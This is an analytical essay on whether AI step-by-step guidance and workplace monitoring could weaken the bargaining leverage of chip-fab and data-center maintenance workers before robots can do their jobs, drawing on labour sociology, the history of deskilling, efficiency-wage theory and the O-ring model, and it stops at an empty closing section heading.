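# Whether AI guidance and workplace monitoring weaken maintenance workers before robots can replace them

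## Where maintenance workers' leverage comes from

Maintainers inspect, service, repair and recalibrate the machines in chip factories, data centers and similar plants. Automation has taken over much of the other manual work there, but people still do the maintenance, which gives them some leverage over the owner. They can win concessions or block a decision by credibly threatening to withhold their work.

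This matters politically because AI systems run on chips and in data centers. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, clerks and railway workers who could refuse an order. A ruler whose power rests on machines depends, for now, on the workers who maintain them, who can also refuse.

Robots able to do all the maintenance would end dependence on maintenance workers, but AI guidance and workplace monitoring could end it earlier. With AI guidance, software gives a worker step-by-step instructions through a screen, headset or glasses and checks the result, so a newcomer might be able to do a veteran's job. Monitoring is the collection and analysis of data on what workers do, say or intend, and it might reveal a strike while workers are still discussing it. Some people expect these two technologies to end maintenance workers' leverage well before robots arrive. Others expect the few remaining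 experts to become harder to defy. Which view is more plausible depends on where the leverage comes from.

### What maintainers do

In a fab, a factory that makes computer chips, silicon wafers go through hundreds of steps in machines that deposit, pattern, etch and clean very thin layers of material. Much of the maintainers' work is preventive maintenance, which means cleaning machines, replacing parts and recalibrating on a schedule, before a machine fails. A technician vents a vacuum chamber, opens it, replaces the worn rings and seals, cleans off the deposits, pumps it down again and runs test wafers until the measurements are back within limits. The job takes attention to detail, but the steps are much the same each time.

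Fault diagnosis is less predictable. When a machine stops with an alarm, or keeps running but produces slightly bad wafers, somebody has to work out whether the cause is a valve, a power supply, a sensor or the machine one step earlier. A technician may see a major repair only once every few years. One example is replacing the light source of a lithography machine, the machine that projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer.

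Data centers need the same kinds of work in different proportions. Staff change filters, test batteries and backup generators, and swap failed disks, memory modules and cables. They trace intermittent network faults and cooling problems, and occasionally replace a transformer or a chiller. A data center tolerates small failures better than a fab does, because software can move work from a failed server to a working one. But a serious fault in power or cooling can shut down a whole hall.

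Many of these workers are not employed by the plant. The makers of fab equipment keep their own field engineers at or near customers' sites, and the makers of generators and chillers send theirs to data centers. Heavy industry has long worked this way. An essay on petrochemical plants in Viewpoint Magazine describes a stable core of company employees, sometimes a minority, alongside a changing group of contractors' workers who help keep the plant running but aren't included in its headcount. A vendor's engineers can weaken the leverage of a plant's own staff, because they are the obvious substitutes during a walkout, but they can also add to workers' leverage by refusing to come.

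### The mechanics of the French tobacco monopoly

The classic evidence that repair workers can hold power far above their rank comes from cigarette factories. The French sociologist Michel Crozier began surveying the French state's tobacco plants in 1956, according to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024). The survey became one of the two case studies in Crozier's book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, published in French in 1963. In the Portuguese edition, *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, Crozier calls the tobacco organisation "the Monopoly".

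In each workshop, between 60 and 120 production workers, most of them women, ran the machines. About a dozen mechanics maintained the machines, and each was solely responsible for three of them, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a teaching case based on the survey. Supervisors kept the production accounts, handed out materials and assigned people to posts. They had no authority over the mechanics, who reported to the plant's technical engineer.

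Rules covered almost everything. Head office set the output norms, seniority decided who got which post, and everyone had a secure job. The workplace was still not calm, though Kuty (1997) remarks in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts* that it should have been, since there was so little left to fight over. Production workers got on well enough with their supervisors, whom they regarded as unimportant, but they resented the mechanics, with whom they had no official relationship.

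Crozier traced the mechanics' leverage to machine stoppages, which were frequent because the raw material varied in quality. Rules specified in detail what should happen after a stoppage, but they couldn't determine when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take, and only the mechanics could do the repair. Production workers had to work harder to make up lost output, and a long stoppage sent them to worse-paid odd jobs or led to a reshuffle of posts. Kuty adds that their pay also fell automatically when output dropped below 85 per cent of the norm, whatever the reason. Since everything else at work was predictable, the mechanics' goodwill mattered a great deal to production workers.

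The survey answers fit this account. When 92 production workers were asked whether mechanics repaired a stopped machine as fast as they could, 33 per cent said yes, 55 per cent said it depended on the mechanic and 12 per cent said no. The women who operated the machines dealt with the mechanic every day and were the least willing to criticise him. Among them, 5 per cent said no, against 25 per cent of the workers who only loaded the machines or collected the output. Crozier takes the operators' mildness as a sign of dependence rather than contentment, because they complained more than the others about their workload and the technical service in general. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only 58 people.

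The mechanics also took care to stay indispensable. They treated an operator's attempt to adjust her own machine as the one unforgivable offence. Supervisors were not allowed to make repairs either, even those who might have been able to. Plans and maintenance instructions had disappeared from the workshops, and the researchers found no written instructions on adjustment or repair in any of the three factories they studied closely. Mechanics tuned each machine individually and taught newcomers by word of mouth, so slowly that young mechanics with experience elsewhere spent their first years frustrated.

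Yet manuals did exist, at head office. Some of what the mechanics knew was presumably tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words and usually learn by practicing beside someone skilled. But some of it was ordinary knowledge that could be written down, and the mechanics kept it off paper because a written record would have weakened them. This matters for AI guidance because an owner can obtain that kind of knowledge much more easily.

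Their position gave the mechanics a great deal of power inside the workshop. They treated the production workers as subordinates, and they wore down the supervisors, who found peace mainly by giving up. They also held the leading posts in the unions, to which three quarters of production workers belonged. Crozier judged that a strike was sure to succeed with the mechanics' support and would very probably fail without it. When production workers grew restive, a hint that the mechanics might form their own union was usually enough to quiet them.

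But the mechanics' power had limits. They always turned up and did competent repairs, and head office eventually got them to look after three machines each instead of two, because everyone knew they had time to spare. Their power also came partly from the way the Monopoly was organised. Other factories, in France and abroad, had comparable stoppages and handled them much better, without the workshop's whole social order depending on them. The Monopoly's mechanics were so strong because rules had removed every other source of uncertainty. In a chapter titled *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, Crozier put it as a paradox: "the more narrowly the organization is regulated, the greater the independence of the experts". He added that this holds only if nobody manages to turn the experts' own task into a routine.

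That condition often fails. In a provincial government office that Crozier also studied, technical specialists lost influence as their difficult judgements became routine decisions. A clerk who worked beside them did elementary work but handled the public, whose unpredictable reactions could embarrass the whole office, and he gained more bargaining power than the specialists. Power went to whoever dealt with what nobody could predict, and skill mattered only as far as it helped with that. Crozier concluded that experts undermine themselves by succeeding, because once a field is understood well enough to be turned into rules and programs, non-experts can apply them.

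Unlike most employers, the Monopoly had no competitors and almost no power to dismiss anyone, so the size of the mechanics' advantage probably does not carry over to a fab. But the advantage was not limited to three factories. According to Université Paris-Saclay, a quicker survey of two thirds of the Monopoly's plants found smaller differences between them than the researchers had expected.

### From one factory to a general theory

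A general theory followed within a decade. In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) treated an organisation as a set of departments that depend on one another, and looked for the sources of power in how work is divided among them rather than in personalities or formal rank. A department is powerful when it meets all three of these conditions: it copes with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt the others, it is central to the workflow, so that trouble there spreads widely and fast, and it is hard to replace. A 2007 abstract by Niv Ahituv and Nava Carmi, available on ScienceGate, gives the same three conditions.

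The tobacco mechanics met all of these conditions. A cleaner does not, even where clean floors are essential, because almost anyone could take over the job tomorrow. In a fab, the theory implies that the people who diagnose faults on the machines that limit total output would have the most power, and those who do scheduled cleaning on machines with backup machines available would have the least.

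Direct tests only modestly support the theory. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. University administration is very different from maintenance work, and the theory's appeal comes more from cases like Crozier's than from this kind of measurement.

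The model also faces an objection of principle. John Child had criticised earlier models of this family for neglecting the processes of power, and Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the new version had the same fault. In the tobacco factories, the mechanics fought to keep themselves hard to replace, and a management with different tools could have fought back. Their replaceability, meaning how quickly and cheaply someone else could do their job to the needed standard, was therefore not a fixed property of their trade.

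### Position and association

Crozier's mechanics and the departments in the 1971 theory did not need to act together to have power, but workers do need to act together to strike. In a 2000 article on class compromise, the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished structural power from associational power. Structural power comes from a worker's position in the economy, such as having a scarce skill in a tight labour market or a job where a stoppage is disruptive. Associational power comes from organising, through bodies such as unions, parties and works councils.

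Workers can have association without much position, as the production workers in the Monopoly did, since someone else could learn to feed a machine fairly quickly. They put up with the mechanics partly because the alliance gave them a position they lacked. A maintainer in a non-union fab may be in the opposite situation, able to cause an expensive delay but with nobody to join in. One technician staying at home leaves the owner with a staffing problem, but if the whole shift stays at home, the owner has to negotiate or find another shift.

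### A simple way to keep accounts

The pieces fit into a small formula. It is an illustration, a way to keep track of the argument, and nobody has estimated it for a real plant. Let *D* be the damage a stoppage does per day, *T* the number of days until replacements have the plant working again, and *p* the chance that joint action starts at all. Then

leverage = *D* × *T* × *p*

which is the loss an owner should expect from provoking the workforce, and so roughly the most that a coldly calculating owner would pay to avoid doing so.

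Suppose a chip fab loses $10 million for each day it is shut down. Training or hiring replacement maintenance workers takes 60 days, and the owner estimates a 30 per cent chance of a walkout over an unpopular decision. Now suppose AI guidance cuts the replacement time to 6 days, or monitoring cuts the chance of a walkout to 3 per cent.

| Case | *D* (per day) | *T* | *p* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
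| Neither technology | $10 million | 60 days | 30% | $180 million |
| AI guidance only | $10 million | 6 days | 30% | $18 million |
| Monitoring only | $10 million | 60 days | 3% | $18 million |
| Both | $10 million | 6 days | 3% | $1.8 million |

Because the factors multiply, AI guidance and monitoring together reduce workers' leverage far more than either does alone, even if neither works perfectly. This is why some fear that workers could lose all their leverage while people still hold every maintenance job.

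The formula leaves out some details, most of which favour the owner. Machines in good order keep running for a while after maintainers leave. Suppose the invented fab can run for ten days before output falls. With neither technology, the owner then faces a 30 per cent chance of 50 days' damage, an expected loss of $150 million. With AI guidance the expected loss is zero, because the replacements start work before output falls. The factors also affect one another. Workers who expect to be replaced within a week are less likely to walk out, so a shorter *T* also lowers *p*.

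*T* differs from task to task, a complication that favours the workers. Replacements might take over the scheduled cleaning in days but still be unable, months later, to find an obscure fault in the one machine that every wafer must pass through. A bottleneck task like this, which still needs a person and without which the rest of the system produces little, can set *T* for the entire plant. So few people may be able to do it that two or three friends, or one stubborn engineer, could withhold the work with little need for joint action.

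In this accounting, AI guidance affects *T* and monitoring affects *p*, but neither lowers *D*. An idle fab loses as much per day with headsets and cameras as it did without them, and it will lose more if chips and computing become more valuable. Workers who remain irreplaceable and can act without giving warning can still threaten to cause that full loss.

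## The case that leverage disappears before the jobs do

In its strongest form, the argument that maintainers will lose their leverage while people still carry out every repair has four steps:

1. Knowledge moves from workers into software. From manuals, sensor logs and recordings of past repairs, AI systems learn what an experienced maintainer would do next.
2. Replacements then need hands and not experience. A careful newcomer with a headset and some safety training can do the job to the needed standard.
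3. Monitoring raises the risk of acting first. A worker who sounds out colleagues about a strike will probably lose the job before enough of them have agreed.
4. The threat to stop work therefore loses its force while people still do the work.

The argument asks nothing of robotics. Software that can diagnose a faulty pump may arrive years before a machine that can unbolt one.

The parts of this argument come from writers with different concerns. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), described how employers take knowledge out of a job so that lower-paid people can do it, which covers the first two premises in a world without AI. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, predict a period in which AI does the thinking and people do the physical work, though their subject is output. Shapiro and Stiglitz's (1984) model of wages and supervision, in *Equilibrium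 Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, partly supports the third premise. The historian David Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, studied managers who tried something similar with early computer-controlled machines and mostly fell short.

### Separating planning from execution

Many scholars of work treat Braverman's book as the founding text of labour process theory, the study of how employers organise and control work, according to the fifty-year retrospective *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*. The book's central figure is Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who began studying factory work in the 1880s. Taylor had been a machinist at the Midvale Steel works before becoming a foreman there. The machinists held output to about a third of what was possible, which they could do because managers didn't know how long a job should take. As foreman, Taylor reckoned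 that the workers together had ten times his knowledge and skill.

Braverman sums up Taylor's remedy in three principles. Managers collect what workers know and turn it into rules and formulas. They move all planning into a separate office. Then they use that office's monopoly of knowledge to dictate each step of the work, usually in written instructions prepared at least a day ahead. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution, and compares the resulting workshop to a hand controlled by "a distant brain".

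Taylor applied the method to complex jobs as well as simple ones. Cutting metal on a lathe involves at least twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. Over twenty-six years Taylor ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests, trying to hold eleven variables constant while changing the twelfth. The tests produced a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job, and machinists had to follow it instead of their own judgement. Taylor said openly that part of the aim was to run the machines with less capable men, who would be cheaper.

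An editorial in the foundry workers' union journal, which Braverman quotes, warned that employers would gather up the scattered knowledge of the craft and hand it back as detailed instructions, giving each worker only what one small task required. That is a fair description of an AI-guided procedure. But the editorial also said the heart of the craft was dealing with difficulties that keep arising because tools, materials and conditions vary. A slide rule is little help with those difficulties, whereas an AI system that follows the job through a camera could change its instructions when a seal sticks or a reading looks odd. This is the best reason to expect the first premise to hold more fully now than it did in Taylor's day.

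Taylor's experience at Midvale fits poorly with the second premise. When the machinists refused to speed up, Taylor taught some capable labourers to run a lathe in return for a promise to work faster. They all learned the trade and then joined the slowdown. Taylor halved their piece rate, but they still held out for a long time, partly because of pressure from other workers outside the plant. Taylor eventually won with the owners' firm backing, after a fight of two or three years. Training the labourers had made the machinists' skill less scarce, but it hadn't made the labourers loyal. AI guidance might help an owner avoid this problem, since replacements who need only a few days' training can come from far away and leave before they make friends.

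### Numerically controlled machine tools

Noble studied a later and more ambitious attempt to take the knowledge out of the machinist's job. After the Second World War, engineers found two ways to automate machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal parts to shape. In record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then repeated those movements, so one machinist's skill could produce many more parts. Numerical control was meant to do without the machinist's skill by having programmers in an office turn the blueprint into coordinates and then into coded instructions on a tape.

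Numerical control prevailed over record-playback. The US Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and Noble accepts that record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts. But he also found that managers disliked record-playback because it left the machinist in charge. After a demonstration, one manager asked for a machine that would follow managers' orders instead of copying a worker's movements.

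Noble's longer history, *Forces of Production* (2011), a reissue of a 1980s book, collects many examples of managers speaking openly about their hopes for the new machines. Managers at Caterpillar Tractor in Illinois wanted to reduce the skills of maintenance staff as well as operators. A 1978 survey of two dozen firms by an MIT research centre found a definite push to deskill operators, and some firms cut both skill requirements and pay. In one dispute, nine of twelve machinists lost their jobs while output rose by 300 per cent, and the three who stayed won an extra 20 cents an hour.

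Yet many employers found they still needed skilled people at the machines. Cutters wore down, castings came in rough, clamped metal sprang back when released, and the tapes contained errors. Operators corrected for all this by hand. Some taught themselves to read the punched tape so they would know where the machine would move next. Firms that had started with unskilled operators often raised the grade of the job, or kept the lower grade on the books and unofficially paid a premium. Those that kept the lower grade presumably hoped the machines would one day need less skill.

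The speed dials that let operators correct the machines also let them slow the machines down. At the TRW plant in Cleveland, supervisors noticed that operators on every shift had set the dials to 80 per cent of the programmed rate. At Brown and Sharpe in Rhode Island, the figure was 70 per cent. Managers responded by programming the machines at 120 or 130 per cent of the speed they wanted. Some locked the dials, but then the quality of the parts suffered.

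Workers also kept some control by acting together. In 1961 an arbitrator ruled that General Motors could not reassign programming from its toolmakers to an engineer outside the union. Late in 1965 General Electric announced lower pay for work on the automated lathes at its plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and the whole workforce walked out in support of the operators. A 1969 study of 22 plants by the machinists' union found that pay, job grades and job losses depended on the union's strength and negotiating skill in each plant. The union had an interest in that conclusion, but a comparison in Noble's essay supports it. Operators at a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had a powerful union, routinely rewrote their machines' programs, while General Electric's operators in Lynn were not allowed to edit the programs on the same types of machine.

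Noble complained that Braverman tended to infer what happened on the shop floor from what managers intended. Noble's own evidence is also slanted, since it comes largely from big plants, and Noble meant the book as a contribution to the labour movement. Kuttner and Fallows raised related doubts in the *New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who ran a company in the trade, wrote that large bureaucratic plants had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines, and that numerical control gave small workshops more flexibility. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills people. If they are right, the erosion argument has even less support from this period.

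A defender of the argument can reply that machinists stayed important because a control tape could not respond to a worn cutter or a bad casting. A system that detects the wear and tells a novice how to correct for it would remove much of the machinist's advantage over the novice. The history of numerical control is therefore good evidence about instructions fixed in advance, but weaker evidence about instructions that change during the job. Trials of AI assistance can directly test whether such changing instructions reduce the advantage of skilled workers.

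### AI-directed human labour

Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, ask how fast physical production could grow once AI can do most human thinking. They expect three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which AI systems direct people who do the physical work. The second is fully autonomous robot factories, which build more robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures.

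AI-directed human labour comes before robots because it requires only better software. Data on office work is plentiful, but data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, whereas building millions of robots takes years.

In this stage workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI system can follow what they do and give each of them specific advice in real time. The same data would help it improve the running of whole factories and coordinate many people on a complicated project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, and the online summary of *The industrial explosion* says that this could happen within a few years. They get the figure by multiplying three rough estimates:

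- **Better workers, about 2×.** Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. AI direction is supposed to bring most workers near that level, or beyond it.
- **Better-run firms, about 3×.** Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm, and better planning is supposed to close most of that gap.
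- **More manual workers, about 2×.** People whose office work has lost its value move into physical jobs.

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of each gain. The estimate assumes that advice can close most of the gap between average and excellent workers, although some of that gap presumably comes from dexterity, stamina and motivation. It also assumes that the gains multiply without reducing one another.

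Even if the tenfold figure is right, it doesn't show whether maintainers can be replaced. A technician who changes seals twice as fast has become more productive, but may be no better at finding an obscure fault. Davidson and Hadshar wrote about output, not bargaining or strikes. They come closest in a footnote, where they say that wages for physical work might rise in this stage, or might become more equal if AI direction makes people "more substitutable". The third estimate matters for leverage, though they had little reason to point this out, because millions of former office workers looking for physical jobs would also be potential replacements.

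Higher output, however, gives workers more leverage, because it makes a stoppage more expensive. In the invented fab, AI guidance and monitoring together cut the owner's expected loss from $180 million to $1.8 million. If a day's production becomes ten times as valuable, the expected loss rises to $18 million, which is still only a tenth of the original. The real increase would be smaller, since prices tend to fall when output grows. But the erosion argument holds only if replacement time and the chance of a walkout fall faster than the cost of a stoppage rises.

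The argument also requires a long enough period in which AI guidance has weakened maintenance workers but robots can't yet replace them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If robots spread at anything like that pace, maintenance workers would soon lose their leverage anyway, and AI guidance would only make that happen slightly sooner.

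### What better detection does to one worker's wage

The sensors that guide a worker can also be used for supervision. The model by Shapiro and Stiglitz is a precise account of what an employer gains from that. An employer who can't watch everyone has to make people afraid of losing their jobs, and dismissal is frightening only if the job is better than the alternative. So the employer pays more than would otherwise be necessary. The model gives the size of the premium, using these symbols:

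- *w* is the wage, and *w*0 is a person's income while unemployed
- *e* is what it costs a worker, in money terms, to work properly instead of shirking
- *q* is the rate at which the employer catches a worker who shirks
- *b* is the rate at which jobs end for other reasons
- *a* is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs
- *r* is the discount rate, which measures how strongly people prefer money now to money later

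All of these are per year. Let *J* be the total value to a worker of having a job and working properly, and *U* the value of being unemployed. The yearly return on each position equals the income it brings plus the expected gain or loss from leaving it:

*rJ* = *w* − *e* − *b*(*J* − *U*)

*rU* = *w*0 + *a*(*J* − *U*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives what a worker loses by being fired:

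*J* − *U* = (*w* − *e* − *w*0) / (*a* + *b* + *r*)

A shirker saves *e* a year but runs an extra risk, *q*, of losing *J* − *U*. Working properly is therefore worthwhile when *q*(*J* − *U*) is at least *e*. Putting in the expression for *J* − *U* and solving for the wage gives the lowest wage at which nobody shirks:

*w* = *w*0 + *e* + *e*(*a* + *b* + *r*) / *q*

This derivation follows a shortcut in Acemoglu's (2024) lecture slides, *Efficiency Wages*. Shapiro and Stiglitz reach the same result by a slightly longer route. The last term is the wage premium that discourages shirking. Because the detection rate *q* is in the denominator, quadrupling it cuts the premium to a quarter.

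Suppose *w*0 is $15,000, *e* is $20,000 and *r* is 0.05. Unemployed people take six months on average to find work (*a* = 2), and jobs last five years (*b* = 0.2). Better monitoring cuts the average time an employer takes to catch a shirker from a year (*q* = 1) to three months (*q* = 4).

| Case | Premium | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitoring | $45,000 | $80,000 |
| Better monitoring at every employer, *a* unchanged | $11,250 | $46,250 |
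| Better monitoring at every employer, *a* rises to 4 | $21,250 | $56,250 |
| Better monitoring at one employer only | $41,250 | $76,250 |

The last two rows are reasons for caution. In the full model, *a* is not fixed. When wages fall, employers hire more people, the unemployed find work sooner and workers fear dismissal less, so the premium falls by less than three-quarters. An employer that improves monitoring, such as a fab that puts cameras in its clean rooms, saves very little unless other employers do much the same, because its workers could still find jobs elsewhere at the old wage.

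Shapiro and Stiglitz's model covers individual effort but not collective refusal to work. Unlike shirkers, who hope to go unnoticed, strikers stop work openly, and they are protected because the employer can't run the plant without them. The model rules out that protection by assuming that all workers are identical and that an employer can immediately replace any of them from the pool of the unemployed. Because the model assumes the second premise, it can't count as evidence for it.

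The model can be stretched to cover the first person who tries to organise a strike, because nobody else shares that person's risk of dismissal yet. In the example, losing the job costs a worker $20,000 under the old monitoring. If detection improves fourfold and the employer cuts the wage as far as the model allows, losing the job costs only $5,000. An organiser is then four times as likely to be caught but has a quarter as much to lose, so the expected penalty is the same as before. Better monitoring therefore deters organising more only if the employer keeps paying above the minimum or has some punishment besides dismissal, such as a blacklist or, more severely, imprisonment by the government.

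### What has to be true

The argument is coherent, but its conclusion depends on several empirical claims, and the history gives reason to doubt some of them:

- With AI guidance, newcomers can diagnose faults and carry out rare repairs within days, to the standard the plant needs. Success at scheduled cleaning is not enough, because one bottleneck task can keep a plant shut.
- The guidance stays accurate after the experienced workers have gone, when machines change and new faults appear that no veteran has explained to the software.
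- Enough replacements exist, can get into the plant and are willing to work during a dispute. They also must not change sides once they are inside, as Taylor's labourers did.
- Monitoring picks out real organising early, without so many false alarms that managers stop acting on it. Amazon's attempts to score the risk of union activity are a test of this.
- Workers who know about the monitoring become more cautious, rather than angrier and readier to act together.
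- Replacement time and the chance of a walkout together fall faster than the cost of a stoppage grows.
- All this happens well before robots can do the same repairs.

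## The case that the remaining experts become more powerful

People who expect maintenance experts to gain power doubt that AI guidance can take a newcomer through the hardest repairs. They argue that part of what an expert knows has never been in a manual. Automation also tends to take over the easy work first, so a larger share of the remaining work is hard. And a fault that only two people can fix becomes more expensive as the rest of the plant improves. The owner of a highly automated fab would then need fewer maintainers but would be hurt more by losing any of them.

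### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". A technician may recognise the sound of a failing pump but be unable to describe it well enough for a colleague to recognise it too. Even carefully written instructions leave out this kind of tacit knowledge.

A study of laser builders gives some idea of how much written sources leave out. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that it had kept secret since first running it in 1968. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build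 one from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone from one.

Even a visit often wasn't enough, because the successful builders didn't fully understand their own lasers. One had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Another laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. For one design, the source laboratory provided equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser,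 couldn't get it to run and gave up.

Some of the missing knowledge was secret. Scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered little, and one admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The tobacco mechanics similarly kept repair instructions off paper. Collins also allowed that better writing might convey what was missing. A later article included scale drawings and part numbers, though the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the people who wrote it.

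The laser study suggests that an owner facing a walkout probably could not get replacements through a difficult repair with documents alone. But in that study a few visits and phone calls often passed the knowledge on, which is much faster than an apprenticeship. Much would depend on whether the equipment maker's engineers were willing to help, because without such contact the wait could be long. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, which scientists elsewhere could not repeat for about twenty years.

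Photocopier repair is closer to a maintainer's daily work. The anthropologist Julian Orr joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1979 and was studying the company's service technicians by 1984. According to a chapter published by Books in Progress, the technicians' daily work was very different from what Xerox thought it was, and they solved the most baffling faults by discussing them. In *Talking About Machines* (1996), Orr describes diagnosis as making a story. Technicians gathered the odd facts about a machine until they had an account that explained them all, and they drew on "war stories" about earlier repairs. These stories were also their main way of keeping up with changes in how the machines behaved.

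The knowledge of Orr's technicians was spread among them, so hiring one away would not have given a competitor all of it. Their habit of talking problems over may also have made it easier to act together in a dispute, though Orr wasn't studying that. But they shared what they knew through stories, and an AI system that listened to enough of their conversations could learn many of those stories. To learn the sound of a failing pump, it would need recordings of actual pumps.

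Software can now learn from such recordings, which is a serious problem for the argument from tacit knowledge. The economist David Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses Polanyi's distinction to separate AI from earlier computing, which could only follow explicit rules. Collins gives strong evidence that a manual can't capture everything an expert knows, but weaker evidence that a system that has observed thousands of repairs can't. With data from enough lasers, such a system might have noticed the transformer before the builders did. Rare faults are harder to learn because they leave few examples.

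### What automation leaves for people to do

Automation also tends to leave those rare faults to people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at operators in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. When the automatic system hands over control, something has usually gone wrong, so the person taking over needs more skill than an ordinary operator.

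Even better written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the plant relies on the operator to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then count on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the whole field of designing work around people. Engineers treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although their procedures and machines would seldom work without it.

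By this reasoning, a fab that automates its cleaning and wafer handling would leave its technicians with the faults that nobody anticipated. That makes experienced people more important, but Bainbridge also explained why they may lose their skills. Physical skills fade without practice, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. An operator who has watched an automatic system for years may handle the controls like a beginner. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Veterans would then be hardest to replace just before they retired, and an owner who depended on them might be left with nobody able to do the work.

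High pay doesn't prove that workers have power in such a plant either. Bainbridge noted that operators whose jobs had shrunk to watching screens sometimes insisted on high wages as the last sign of a status their work no longer justified. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

### The value of the last human task

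Economists have a simple model of why one remaining human task can matter so much. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle had thousands of parts, and the failure of one kind was enough. In the model, a product requires *n* tasks, and the quality *q* of each is the share of the product's full value that survives that task on average. A *q* of 0.95 could mean that the worker does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and ruins the product the other 5 per cent. Expected output is

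*y* = *k*ᵃ × *nB* × (*q*1 × *q*2 × … × *q*n)

where *k* is capital, *a* sets how much extra capital helps, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Because the qualities multiply, extra people can't make up for poor work. Two mediocre chefs are not a substitute for one good one.

Suppose a plant depends on ten tasks, each with a quality of 0.95. With capital held fixed, output is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60 of the maximum. If the quality of one task, fault diagnosis, drops to 0.5, output falls to about 0.32, a loss of 0.28. If machines take over the other nine tasks and do them at 0.999, output rises to about 0.94 with the expert still diagnosing at 0.95. The same drop in diagnosis then reduces output to about 0.50, a loss of about 0.45.

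The plant loses 47 per cent of its output in both cases. The expert's absence reduces output by more after automation only because the plant is producing more, which limits how far the example applies to a fab. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and if each had a quality of 0.95, almost no good chips would come out. Most steps in a working fab must already be far better than that, so automating them can't raise the value of diagnosis much by improving quality. Automation could still raise it by making the fab larger or faster.

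Kremer also considered production in stages, where a mistake late in the process wastes all the earlier work. In his model, the most reliable workers therefore work at the late stages. It would likewise be expensive to leave a newcomer in charge of a machine that handles nearly finished wafers.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to AI and add a limit on the worker's time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend the freed hours doing the others better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. For example, a technician who no longer fills in maintenance logs has more time to trace a fault. They show that workers' income can rise while automation is partial, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. They also warn against forecasting job losses from the average share of tasks that AI can do, because two jobs with the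 same average may fare very differently if one contains a task that everything else depends on.

Autor makes a similar point about the whole economy by asking whether anyone would notice if workers stayed home. They would as long as some essential tasks need people, because the value of an extra worker then grows as fast as total output. Autor's slides also cover a 2025 model by Jones and Tonetti in which infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent, because other tasks would still limit output. In that model, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100 per cent if some tasks permanently need people. Once machines can do everything, however, a worker is worth only the computing power their work saves, so it wouldn't matter whether people worked, even though there would still be plenty to do.

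The period in between could be long. Inventors first developed mechanical telephone switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) found that the company took nearly a century to automate switching because it was tied to almost everything else the company did. Repairs pose some of the same difficulty, since reading a log, opening a chamber and interpreting a measurement follow one another closely. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI carries out less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered among steps it can't.

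### A valuable task and a replaceable worker

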